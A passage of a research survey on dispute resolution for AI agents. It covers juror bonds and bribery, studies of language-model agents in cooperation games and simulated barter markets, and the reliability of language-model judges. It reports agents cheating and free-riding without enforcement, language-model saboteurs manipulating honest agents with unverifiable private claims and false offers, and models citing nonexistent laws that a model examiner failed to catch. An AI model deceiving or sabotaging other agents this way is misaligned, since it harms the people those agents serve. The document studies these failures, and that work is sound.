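An appeal to a larger panel can correct mistakes and make bribery more expensive. Suppose each juror is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and earns $1. Each also puts up a $5 deposit and loses it if they vote with the minority. To buy a majority outright, a briber must offer each juror more than $6. The bond in the table is the minimum for a $20 dispute when the winner takes the loser's bond.

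| Jurors | Chance of a wrong verdict | Minimum bond | Cost of buying a majority | Jurors' fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | $15.00 | $6 | $1 |
| 3 | 21.6% | $7.61 | $12 | $3 |
| 7 | 12.6% | $3.37 | $24 | $7 |
| 15 | 5% | $1.11 | $48 | $15 |

Bribing three jurors is worthwhile for a $20 prize, but bribing seven is not. Fees also add up with each larger panel, and a case that goes through panels of three, seven and fifteen jurors costs $25, more than the file is worth. Most cases should never get that far, because bribing the first panel is less useful when a larger one could follow.

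Making the loser of an appeal pay for it discourages appeals that are likely to fail. If a panel of three has wrongly ruled against an honest seller, an appeal to seven jurors has an 87% chance of success and is worth about $16.60 on average, after allowing for the risk of paying the $7 fee. A cheat that rightly lost has a 13% chance, so appealing would cost it $3.60 on average. A poor agent may still be unable to pay the fee upfront, and a rich opponent can exploit that by appealing whenever it loses.

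Appeals can also determine what earlier jurors earn. In one scheme that Buterin discusses, each round of voting decides which jurors from the previous round deserved a reward. An attacker that wanted to win without paying would have to corrupt every later round too. But if jurors expect the attacker to buy a single future round outright, they have reason to side with it now, so corrupting thousands of rounds costs little more than corrupting one.

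Larger panels can even make bribery cheaper. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) examines bribes to miners, who maintain some blockchains. A small miner's choice barely affects whether an attack succeeds, and others bear most of the damage if it does, so a small bribe may be enough. The same would apply to jurors whose main reason for honesty is that a corrupt verdict would reduce the value of their tokens, because one juror's vote is much less likely to decide the case on a panel of fifteen than on a panel of three.

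The accuracy figures in the table also depend on jurors making independent mistakes. If a seller's misleading evidence fools most of the first panel, it may also fool most of the second. Fifteen jurors running the same language model would cost $15 and might be hardly more accurate than one.

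## Experiments that give language-model agents these institutions

The theory of reputation, contracts and escrow assumes that players work out which action benefits them most and take it. Language models may not behave this way. A model might refuse a contract that would help it, or cheat when honesty would benefit it more. Researchers have therefore begun to build these institutions into games and simulated markets to see how models behave.

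### Four games under six sets of rules

Along with the theorem described earlier, Tewolde and colleagues reported a broad comparison called CoopEval. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small model Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, only one of which reasons before answering. They instructed each model to maximise its own points. They left out the names of the games and gave the actions neutral labels to discourage models from reciting textbook answers.

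In each of the four games, self-interest leads to a result that is worse for everyone:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** This has the usual payoffs, so mutual honesty brings each player 2 and mutual cheating 1.
- **Public goods game.** Three players each decide whether to put 1 point into a pool. The pool grows by half, and all three get an equal share whether or not they paid in.
- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its own price plus $2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus $2. Each therefore wants to undercut the other, until both charge $2.
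- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

Under repetition, the same players kept playing each other, with an 80% chance of another round after each one, and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, they met a random new partner every round. In a first-order version, they saw what that partner had done in its last three rounds. In a higher-order version, they also saw what the partner's earlier partners had done, which helps distinguish a player that cheated from one that was punishing a cheat. For mediators and contracts, every player proposed a design, the players voted, and they played once under the winning proposal. They could still refuse to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract.

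Tewolde and colleagues collected more than 50,000 decisions. The table shows how much of the possible gain the players achieved, where 0% is the payoff if everyone cheats and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The figures for single games are the reported payoffs converted to this scale.

| Institution | All games | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
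| None | 7% | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Repetition | 59% | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% |
| First-order reputation | 32% | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% |
| Higher-order reputation | 23% | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% |
| Mediator | 70% | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% |
| Contract | 80% | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% |

Although all these institutions can in theory support full cooperation, the models came much closer to it under some than under others. Contracts did best overall, but nearly all of their lead over mediators came from the public goods game. That game has three players, so there are more chances for a weak model to undermine mediation by failing to delegate.

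### A good record that earned little trust

Reputation did worst. Oddly, agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. If the partner had cheated in the previous round, agents cheated it 80–100% of the time.

Timing may be part of the explanation. Partners lack a history only in the first round, so comparing them with other partners also means comparing the first round with later ones. By the later rounds, someone else may have cheated the agent and made it wary of everyone. The models' written reasoning fits this account. Under reputation, the reasoning for 58% of decisions included uncertainty about what the other player would do, and reciprocity did not feature as a reason. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that free-riding may look easier to get away with when partners keep changing, and that a few cheats can reduce cooperation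 across the group.

If the record itself caused the distrust, an agent in an open market would do better to change its name after every deal, even an honest one. This is the opposite of "paying your dues", which gives agents a reason to keep an old name.

The models also scored lower when another round was more likely, the opposite of what theory predicts. In the prisoner's dilemma with first-order reputation, they averaged 1.54 points a round when the chance of another round was 70%, 1.41 when it was 80% and 1.32 when it was 90%. Showing them two rounds of history instead of three also improved cooperation. These tests covered only one game, but they cast doubt on the idea that an agent will be honest simply because it expects thousands more deals.

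### What happens when users switch models

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which users move to whichever models earn the most. All six models began with equal shares, and over 1,000 steps the better earners gained share from the others. Without an institution, the outcome fell from 7% of the possible gain to 2%, because the few cooperative players lost share. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it rose to at least 99%.

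The public goods game under contracts suggests why. At first, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had cheated. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that full cooperation brings. Both figures have wide margins of error, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A model that depends on generous partners earns less as the population changes. In one simulation of this game, Qwen began as the second-best earner and finished as the second-worst.

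The same simulation could not sensibly be run for reputation, so the near-perfect results may not extend to it. This kind of selection also removes only models whose users care about points, so a saboteur with some other aim will stay in the market however little it earns.

### The contracts and mediators that agents wrote

Most of the models wrote good rules for themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was roughly a fifth lower in the other two games. Contracts made cooperation weakly dominant in 94% of proposals for the public goods game and 81% for the prisoner's dilemma, but most models achieved this only 50–67% of the time in the trust game.

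The players needed only one good proposal, and they could usually recognise it. In most of the games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70–90% of the time, and players accepted the winning contract even more often. Mediation was less reliable at the last step, because GPT-4o and Qwen did not delegate to the mediator consistently. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that one action was best and then chose partly at random to "stay unpredictable".

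Unlike real traders, the players knew every possible action and its exact payoff from their instructions. A buyer of address files would have to estimate what a bad record will cost it before it could write an equally good contract.

### A market with saboteurs

Ng and Shen tested eight conditions in a simulated market. Its 18 agents all run DeepSeek-V3, and each makes one of three goods and wants only the other two. A unit costs 1 point to make and is worth 3 to an agent that wants it, so a one-for-one swap earns each side 2. Stocks shrink by 20% each round, which discourages hoarding. Agents barter with seven to nine neighbours, send messages and keep a record of how each partner has behaved. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and send nothing back.

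The market ran for 200 rounds under each condition. The saboteurs were simple programs that always took the goods and never delivered. Ng and Shen raised their number to four in round 51, eight in round 101 and 16 in round 151, when they made up nearly half the market. The table gives the average points an honest agent earned.

| Condition | How it works | Rounds 1–50, no saboteurs | Rounds 151–200, 16 saboteurs | All 200 rounds |
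|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program can carry out the trade | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Changing partners | Agents see public scores and can cut or request links | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator | Software monitors agents, then warns, fines or suspends them | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | No formal institution | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | A party that breaks a signed contract pays the other 6 points | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
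| Reputation | Everyone sees a score for each agent | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints court | Victims can pay to file a complaint | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Sanctions | An agent can spend 1 point to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The market worked fairly well with messages alone, whereas the models in CoopEval cheated almost everywhere without an institution. This is probably because "messages only" already includes weak forms of two institutions. Neighbours trade with each other repeatedly, and each agent remembers who cheated it.

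Mediation here works more like escrow than like a mediator in game theory. If both agents delegate the trade to the program, it makes the exchange and neither can withhold its goods. Agents used mediation for 57.8% of trades, and no agent cheated in the rest. Mediation was free, so cost did not discourage agents from using it.

Contracts did worse than messages alone, although they did best in CoopEval. The players in CoopEval agreed on one contract and played one game, whereas the agents in the market had to propose, review and sign a contract for each trade. The market agents created 4,817 contracts, rejected 723 of them and let 725 expire. They broke 21.3% of the contracts that came due. The fixed penalty may be partly responsible. It is large for a trade of one unit, but an agent that fails to deliver five units might make up to 15 points by swapping them elsewhere.

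Ng and Shen blame the contracts' poor result on this friction, which cut the number of trades to 2,717, from 12,563 with messages alone. But the number of trades is a poor guide to welfare. Compared with agents that had only messages, agents with contracts made about a fifth as many trades but earned only about 7% less, and agents with mediation made a third fewer trades but earned 29% more.

The reputation score had the weakness described earlier, because each trade counted for only a tenth of it and one theft barely lowered a good score. Every agent also started with a perfect score, so a newly arrived saboteur looked as trustworthy as the most reliable long-standing agent.

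### Why the complaints court did badly

An agent in the court condition could spend 1 point to file a complaint. An adjudicator then checked a public ledger of trades. If the accused was guilty, it lost 5 points and the victim received 3. If the complaint was false or invalid, the filer lost another 2 points.

Ng and Shen conclude that the fee and the risk of a fine deterred agents from complaining, so cheats were rarely punished. But under these rules a genuine victim had good reason to complain, because it would receive 3 points for a fee of 1 and the ledger would prove its case. If agents failed to complain about small thefts, they were misjudging their own interests. A cheat that failed to deliver one unit gained at most 3 points and risked losing 5, so it would lose points on average if victims complained more than 60% of the time. The rules were less suitable for large trades, because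 the fine and the compensation stayed the same however much the cheat took.

Disuse cannot be the whole explanation either, because agents with a court that nobody uses should earn about as much as agents with messages alone. In the first 50 rounds, before any saboteur arrived, agents with a court earned 206 points and agents with messages alone earned 318. Perhaps the agents with a court traded less, or wasted points on bad complaints. Sanctions raise the same puzzle, since Ng and Shen say that agents left the punishing to others. Each sanction destroys 4 points in total, so a few feuds among ordinary agents could have caused much of the loss.

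Chance could also explain the result, because Ng and Shen ran each condition only once. Unlike mediation, the court charged its users and acted only after the theft, so its result is evidence only against this badly priced court. A court that refunded the fee to winners and scaled its awards to the loss might do much better.

### An attack that mediation did not stop

Ng and Shen next replaced the simple saboteurs with language-model agents and tried six versions of their instructions. Under the most damaging version, honest agents with mediation earned 1,350 points, 13.3% less than the 1,556 they earned with the simple saboteurs. The 13.3% therefore excludes any harm the simple saboteurs already caused.

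These saboteurs sent private messages that began with a real trade from the public ledger and added a claim about motives that nobody could check. For example, they told an agent that its partner had dealt with it fairly but was saving its best offers for someone else. They also made attractive offers that they never meant to honour. In rounds 51–100, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367. Mediation could guarantee a trade once two agents had agreed to it, but it could not stop lies from preventing an agreement.

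Ng and Shen call mediation robust because honest agents went on earning points. That standard is easy to meet, since honest agents came out ahead in all eight conditions with the simple saboteurs. Ng and Shen also tested the cleverer attacks only against mediation, so readers can't compare it with the other institutions under those attacks. One of the other attacks raised honest agents' earnings by 14%. Ng and Shen think those saboteurs helped by giving the market more trading partners. If the increase was due to chance instead, chance could also explain the 13.3% fall and the smaller gaps between contracts, reputation and messages alone.

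### Dropping a bad partner

Agents that could change partners did better than agents that could only see scores. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) had already found a large effect of this kind in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems). Their system, RepuNet, has no central register. After each meeting, an agent writes a short description of its partner and a score between −1 and 1. It then decides whether to stay connected to that partner and whether to gossip about it.

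Twenty agents running GPT-4o mini faced three situations: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary scheme to save energy, and an investment game in which the agent holding the money could break its promise to share the returns. The table shows how often agents cooperated at the end, averaged over five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy scheme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
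| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

In RepuNet, agents with good reputations formed clusters and cut off the cheats, whereas agents in CoopEval had to play whichever partner they drew. This difference may be the main reason reputation worked so much better in RepuNet, and it fits the law merchant model, which also depends on merchants refusing to trade. But Ren and colleagues also told some of RepuNet's agents to care about the group, and they used an older and weaker model.

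About 90% of the gossip in the energy scheme was positive, much like the ratings on eBay. Removing gossip made little difference, probably because 20 agents meet often enough to learn from experience. In a market of thousands, a buyer may never meet the same seller twice, so it would have to rely on other agents' reports, and flattering reports would do more harm.

### Fines from a regulator and from other agents

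Ng and Shen took the idea for their regulator from a scheme against cartels. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated firms that choose how much to sell and can collude by dividing the market, with each leaving some products to its rival. They compared three regimes: no rules, instructions to the firms that forbade collusion, and software that enforced a "governance graph", a public set of rules for monitoring firms and increasing their penalties. The system also keeps a log that nobody can alter.

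Enforcement reduced market division compared with both other regimes, including the one with a written ban but no penalties. The researchers measured collusion by how far firms specialised and how concentrated sales became. Firms can also specialise for innocent reasons, such as lower costs, so a real regulator would need a good estimate of how much they would specialise under honest competition.

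In the barter market, the regulator looked for signs such as cheating in more than 40% of recent trades. It first warned offenders, then fined them 2, 4 and 6 points, and then suspended them for three rounds. Honest agents earned 7% more than they did with messages alone, a difference too small to mean much in a single run. Their earnings were the most equal of any condition. The Gini coefficient, where 0 is complete equality, was 0.068 in the regulator's market and 0.221 in the mediated one.

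A regulator punishes automatically, but when agents have to pay to punish cheats themselves, each has an incentive to leave it to others. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in public goods games. According to Ng and Shen's summary, contribution rates were 69–94% for ordinary language models and 27–63% for OpenAI's o1 and o3 series reasoning models, which also produced explicit arguments for free-riding.

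Newer models may no longer show this difference. In CoopEval, the models that did not reason first also cheated when there was no institution, except GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which still cooperated about half the time in most games. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that this is because developers now train all their models on examples of reasoning.

### A court that favours one side

The barter market's court used the ledger to decide who was right. In *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a language model judged the cases, and the researchers varied how fair the court was. The simulation followed a company and three workers over four months. The same model, DeepSeek-Chat, made the parties' decisions and ran the legal system. The company tried to maximise profit. The workers wanted money, shorter hours and safe conditions, and could negotiate, strike or sue. The researchers ran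 each setting six times.

With no law, the workers' welfare averaged 58.75 on the study's scale. When laws could develop in response to lawsuits, it averaged 67.52. The company kept looking for new loopholes as the old ones closed. Welfare averaged 69.63 when filing a lawsuit counted as absence from work and 74.72 when it did not. Both differences are in the expected direction but small relative to the variation in the data, so six runs are not enough to be confident in them.

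Bias had a clearer effect. In one setting, any ruling or new law that favoured the workers had a 70% chance of being reversed in the company's favour. The workers filed 3.7 lawsuits on average instead of 7, and the company filed 4.3 instead of 0.8. In a market of AI agents, this could happen without bribery, because a language-model judge that systematically prefers one kind of evidence or argument would attract lawsuits from whoever could supply it.

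In a separate part of the study, Wang and colleagues had a model play 10,000 people who were tempted to commit a crime. In the simulation of one country, crime rates fell as the described punishment became more severe and reached zero once serious consequences were likely. But the model was predicting how people would respond to legal threats. An agent acting for itself or its principal might respond differently, since nobody can send it to prison.

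### What the simulations assume

Enforcement never fails in CoopEval or the barter market. The software moves points as a contract requires and can always collect a fine, and no agent empties its account and disappears. CoopEval's 80% figure for contracts is therefore probably too high for agents that hold little money and have no traceable principal.

The software also detects every breach without error. If the prisoner's dilemma contract relied on the earlier test of 100 address records, the penalty for cheating would have to be about 2.4 instead of just over 1, and honest sellers would sometimes have to pay it too.

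Agents' identities are also fixed. After new saboteurs arrived in the barter market, honest agents needed 10 to 20 rounds to learn to avoid them or use mediation. If a saboteur could change its name every ten rounds, the market might never recover, because honest agents would keep treating it as a newcomer. Researchers could test this. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes a market of four expert sellers and four customers in which, under some conditions, the sellers' labels change at random between rounds, so customers cannot tell which seller treated them badly. The design combines this with rules on liability and on whether customers can verify what they received.

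Finally, these experiments use only a few models. Every trader in the barter market ran DeepSeek-V3, and so did the cleverer saboteurs. Copies of one model may understand each other's proposals unusually well, but they may also share blind spots that an attacker with a different model could exploit. CoopEval used six models from several companies, but all date from 2024 or 2025. The barter market's adjudicator had an even easier task than the traders, because it could look up the answer in a ledger. In a dispute over whether an address file is good enough, a judge would have to weigh two conflicting accounts.

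## How accurately and consistently language models decide disputes

A language model can weigh two conflicting accounts much faster than a person, so it is an obvious candidate to judge disputes over $20 jobs. Even when neither side tries to manipulate it, how good a judge it seems depends on whether researchers measure agreement, consistency or correctness. Agreement is how often the model reaches the same result as a human judge or a vote. Consistency is how often it gives the same answer when someone repeats or rewords the case. Correctness is how often it is right, which researchers can measure only if they know the truth from another source.

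A judge that always sides with the buyer is perfectly consistent. If buyers win 90% of cases before human judges, it agrees with those judges 90% of the time, but it rules against every honest seller. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between reliability and validity, and argues that people have adopted language-model judges faster than anyone has tested them for either.

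### Disputed bets on Polymarket

Polymarket is a website where people bet on events such as elections. If users dispute how a bet should be settled, the question can go to a vote among holders of a token issued by UMA, a blockchain protocol. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, took 259 disputed questions that had since been resolved and asked five models with web access to settle them under Polymarket's rules. They asked each model each question three times and used its majority answer.

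| Model | Agreed with UMA's result | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

Only four questions separate the top three models, so their order means little. A model can be more consistent without agreeing with UMA more often. The search version of GPT-4o repeated its own answers far more reliably than the ordinary version but matched UMA's less often.

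Agreement with a vote is an imperfect measure of a model's accuracy, because the voters can be wrong. People traded more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit before July 2025. He appeared in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and the vote went to "No". Some traders complained that a few large token holders had too much power. If such holders did push a vote to the worse answer, a model that gave the better one would lose a point.

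The models may also have seen some of UMA's decisions. Wen and colleagues relied only on an instruction to use information from before each decision, so a search could still have returned a later page that reported the outcome. The model built for searching agreed with UMA least often, so leaked answers probably don't explain all of the high scores. Researchers could rule out leaks by testing models on questions that are still awaiting a decision.

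Some of the questions may never have reached a vote. Wen and colleagues give the typical record as "proposed", "disputed", "proposed", "resolved", which suggests that a second answer stood because nobody challenged it. Questions settled without a vote were probably easier. A comparison with a simple rule, such as always answering "No", would also help, but the study compares the models only with chance.

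Wen and colleagues also tested whether four models could predict disputes from the rules for 1,098 questions, half of which users had disputed. The models classified 40–57% correctly, when guessing would get 50%, and none caught much more than a third of the disputed questions. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from outside events, such as conflicting news reports, rather than from the wording of the rules. The suit question doesn't fit this explanation, since everyone could see what the president wore and the argument was about the word "suit". The models may instead be bad at noticing vague terms. If so, two agents can't count on a model to warn them that "valid" needs a definition in their contract.

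### Insurance claims and domain names

Polymarket questions usually concern a public event, but most commercial disputes depend on the parties' own evidence and arguments. *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models on 104 car insurance disputes from India's national consumer commission and 351 disputes over internet domain names. In the domain-name cases, a trademark owner complained that someone had registered a web address too similar to its mark.

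The researchers first had the models summarize each published decision, listing the agreed facts, points of disagreement, arguments and relevant rules. They then removed the outcome and asked the models which side was stronger. In the insurance disputes, the models picked the winner 44–71% of the time when asked directly, while always choosing the policyholder would have scored 66%. The models did better when they first rated each argument as strong or weak, and a majority vote of all three then reached 80%. This change in instructions raised Mistral's score from 44% to 77% on the same cases.

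These scores may still be too high. Judges often describe the facts in a way that supports their decision, so the summaries could have contained clues to the winner even without the outcome. In the insurance cases, Pawar and colleagues also used the same three models to read the decisions and record who had won.

The models were worse at deciding what the winner should get. On individual demands, such as interest on a late payment, the best accuracy was 63% for both kinds of dispute, compared with about 60% for always giving the more common answer. An adjudicator ordering a partial refund for the address file would face this harder task.

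In the domain-name disputes, the highest accuracy was 73%, while always choosing the complainant would have scored 67%. All three models were biased towards complainants, and Mistral chose the complainant in all but two disputes. Llama was the most balanced under the best instructions. It decided 72% of all disputes correctly but only 31% of those that the respondent had won, so it must have been right in more than 90% of those that the complainant had won.

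A bond can't correct a bias of that size. Suppose a buyer complains about a good address file, the seller contests the complaint, and the winner takes the loser's bond. If the judge wrongly sides with the buyer 69% of the time, the false complaint earns $17.60 on average with a $10 bond and $32.80 with a $50 bond, so larger bonds encourage false complaints. A judge might reject a baseless complaint more easily than a trademark owner's, but a platform would need to know its judge's error rate for each side, because the bias may not be visible in the overall rate.

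### The same case, repeated or reworded

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether language models give the same answer each time they receive the same legal question. They used 500 cases from US federal appeals courts in which the judges had split two to one. They had OpenAI's o1 model summarise each case in about 665 words, with the names changed and the best arguments for each side. They then asked three other models who should win, 20 times per case. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero.

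Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A case counted as unstable if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest, and for GPT-4o and Gemini many of the unstable cases were close to unanimous. A single query is therefore more likely to return the model's usual answer than these percentages suggest. The instability may come from the companies' servers, which can carry out the same arithmetic in a different order each time. When a legal expert compared conflicting answers from the same model, none of the analysis was unsound, and the answers differed only in the weight they gave to each argument.

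A platform could ask a model several times and take the majority answer, but this helps only modestly in close cases. If a model favours the seller in 14 runs out of 20, a majority of three runs will still favour the buyer about 22% of the time, compared with 30% for a single run. Making a model always give the same answer can also reduce its agreement with human graders. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found this effect in models that grade written text, whose grades otherwise varied between runs.

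More consistent answers would not have been much more accurate on the split appeals. The three models agreed with the courts in only 46–54% of their answers. This low agreement is unsurprising, because the cases had divided experienced judges and the models had only a short summary instead of the full record. Still, a company that lost such a case before a model would have little reason to think the result was better than a coin toss.

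Small changes in wording have a larger effect. In one US case, a judge asked a language model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He reasoned that a model trained on so much everyday writing should reflect how people use the word. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Prompting from the bench*, using 138 invented insurance disputes and answers to them from more than 1,300 people. They put each dispute to 15 models in nine wordings. Some wordings reversed the order of the possible answers. Others asked whether the model agreed that the customer was covered, or whether it agreed that the customer was not covered.

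Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. This standard is harsh because some of the wordings, such as asking whether one disagrees that the customer is not covered, would confuse people too. GPT-4, the most consistent model, gave the same verdict under at least seven wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. But even without the four most disruptive wordings, the verdicts were unanimous only a third of the time. Purushothama and colleagues also describe earlier work with similar results. Jonathan Choi tested 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal questions and found that answers depended considerably on the wording, and Waldon and others showed that subtle edits could change a model's verdict.

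The plainest wording worked best for GPT-4. Its answers matched what most people thought in 83% of the disputes, but the researchers chose the cut-off for this comparison after seeing people's answers. Always saying the customer was covered would have scored 61%. Some of GPT-4's mistakes were large. In one dispute, a sculptor filled her bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint damaged her walls. Her policy covered a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured paying the claim, but only 17% of people thought the policy covered it.

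To keep its wording consistent, a platform can ask one fixed question in every case, but its choice of question and model will then determine some of the outcomes. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study, any two models disagreed in 21–30% of their answers. John Rizner, who works for a legal software company, argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that choosing a language model is a legal judgment. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a contract is a promise that one ought to keep or an option to perform or pay damages, and a model's answers may favor either view. Buyer and seller agents could reduce later arguments by naming the model, its version and the exact question in their contract.

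### When a clear rule applies

Models seem to do much better when the law gives a definite answer. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, whereas GPT-4o, like law students tested earlier, responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy.

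In a 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described another experiment, in which human judges and language models decided which jurisdiction's law should govern a case. The models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes, while the human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes about the facts or the law.

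Posner thinks this rigidity may be a weakness in a court, where judges use experience and a sense of fairness as well as rules. It seems less of a drawback in a dispute between agents over an address file, because neither agent deserves sympathy and both would benefit from knowing in advance how the judge will apply their contract. But applying the contract strictly is useful only if it says what the parties meant.

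Posner also warns that the reasons a model gives may not be what led to its decision. On appeal, a second judge could therefore find the written reasons convincing even if they had nothing to do with the verdict.

### An examiner that missed the mistakes

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested models as judges and as examiners of other models' work. Three models took the 2025 exam for prospective members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. They had the same time limits as human candidates, and in the written part they had to decide a case and justify the decision. The official committee marked their answers, and so did GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

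| Candidate | Committee's mark (out of 100) | GPT-4o's mark (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50. The committee's and GPT-4o's scores differed most on the use of legal provisions, where the committee gave all three models 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave each of them 28. The models had cited articles that did not exist or did not apply. The committee noted that GPT-4.1's answer looked like a genuine judgment until read carefully. This appearance apparently misled GPT-4o, even though it had been given the right answer.

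GPT-4o's failure as an examiner is more worrying for disputes between AI agents than the candidates' failure as judges. The exam rewarded legal reasoning more than the result, and the committee thought Claude's ruling was largely correct even though its reasoning was poor. The parties to a $20 dispute might accept such a ruling. But a judge that can't tell competent work from a polished imitation is of little use in a dispute about quality. This was one exam with three answers, so the size of the gap may not be typical. Still, GPT-4o barely distinguished between answers that the committee marked at 37 and 8, which is hard to attribute to chance.

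### Order, length and style

Researchers have identified several biases that could lead a language model to decide a dispute wrongly. Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, such as first. Length bias favours the longer text, and self-preference favours text written by the judge's own model or by similar ones. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) examined the first two in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, an early study of models that grade chatbots.

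In the insurance experiment, two of the nine wordings asked the models to choose between "John is covered" and "John is not covered", and differed only in which option came first. The verdict differed from a model's usual one in 39% of cases with "covered" first and in 24% with "not covered" first, so reversing the options must have changed at least 15% of verdicts. Most of these models were small, and order may affect a newer or larger one much less. A platform can test its own judge by submitting each case twice, with the buyer's statement first and then with the seller's, and treat both verdicts as doubtful if they differ.

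Position bias could also have affected the study of split appeals. The models agreed with one another in 70–79% of their answers, but with the courts only about half the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the models may have agreed because the summaries favoured one side or because the models had similar training. A shared preference for the party whose arguments came first would also make the models agree with one another, and the study does not report reversing the order.

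The Polish exam offers weak evidence about the other two biases. GPT-4o gave its highest mark to Claude's answer, which was the longest at more than 3,500 words, whereas the committee preferred GPT-4.1's. The difference of two points is too small to establish length bias. GPT-4o also didn't favour GPT-4.1, which comes from the same company. It may have been too generous to machine-written text in general, but showing this would have required its marks for human candidates. In a dispute between two AI agents, a general preference for machine-written text would help both sides equally, while a preference for one model's style would help whichever side used that model.

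### Checkable facts and judgments of quality

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared 11 models with human judges on 20 datasets and found that how closely they agreed depended heavily on what was being judged. In the Polish study, accuracy also varied by task within a single legal procedure. Before the exam, Karp and colleagues had models extract formal details from 101 real appeals, such as whether the appellant had notified the public body and how much it had paid in fees. GPT-4.1 was correct about 98% of the time. Some of these details were nearly the same in every case, which made high scores easier, but the models still did far worse on legal reasoning.

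In the dispute over the address file, an ordinary program can confirm that the file arrived on time, contains 10,000 records and uses the right format. Whether 98% of the addresses receive mail is also a factual question, but even an excellent judge can't answer it reliably from a test of 100 records. The judge should order a larger sample before weighing the parties' arguments.

Whether "valid" means correctly formatted or deliverable is a question of interpretation, like the meaning of "landscaping". If the contract had asked only for a "professionally cleaned" file, the judge would have to assess quality, which GPT-4o did very badly in the exam. Agents can therefore make their disputes easier to judge by agreeing on measurable terms, though a seller may then do only what those terms measure.

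These differences affect how large a bond has to be. The table applies the earlier formula to a $20 dispute in which the winner takes the loser's bond. It uses the most accurate judge in each study and counts every disagreement with the human result as an error.

| Task | Agreement with the human result | Always giving the commonest answer | Minimum bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal yes-or-no details of Polish appeals | 98.6% | Not reported | $0.29 |
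| Disputed Polymarket questions | 89.6% | Not reported | $2.63 |
| Meaning of insurance terms | 83% | 61% | $5.15 |
| Car insurance disputes | 80% | 66% | $6.67 |
| Domain-name disputes | 73% | 67% | $11.74 |
| Split US appeals | 53.9% | Not reported | $119 |

Current models may need smaller bonds than these. The newest model named in these studies is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and on Polymarket it agreed with UMA's results considerably more often than GPT-4o did. Better models should make fewer mistakes in disputes that have a correct answer, but they may not agree with people more often in cases like the split appeals, where the people themselves disagree.

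None of these studies tested disputes between AI agents. Such disputes could be easier to judge, because agents can keep complete records of their messages and state their terms precisely, or harder, because there may be no past decisions to follow. Researchers could find out by planting a known number of bad records in address files and having buyer and seller agents argue over the results of a sample. Comparing each verdict with the true number would measure correctness directly and show how quickly the judge's accuracy falls as the share of good records in the file gets closer to 98%.

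## Language-model judges when the parties try to influence them

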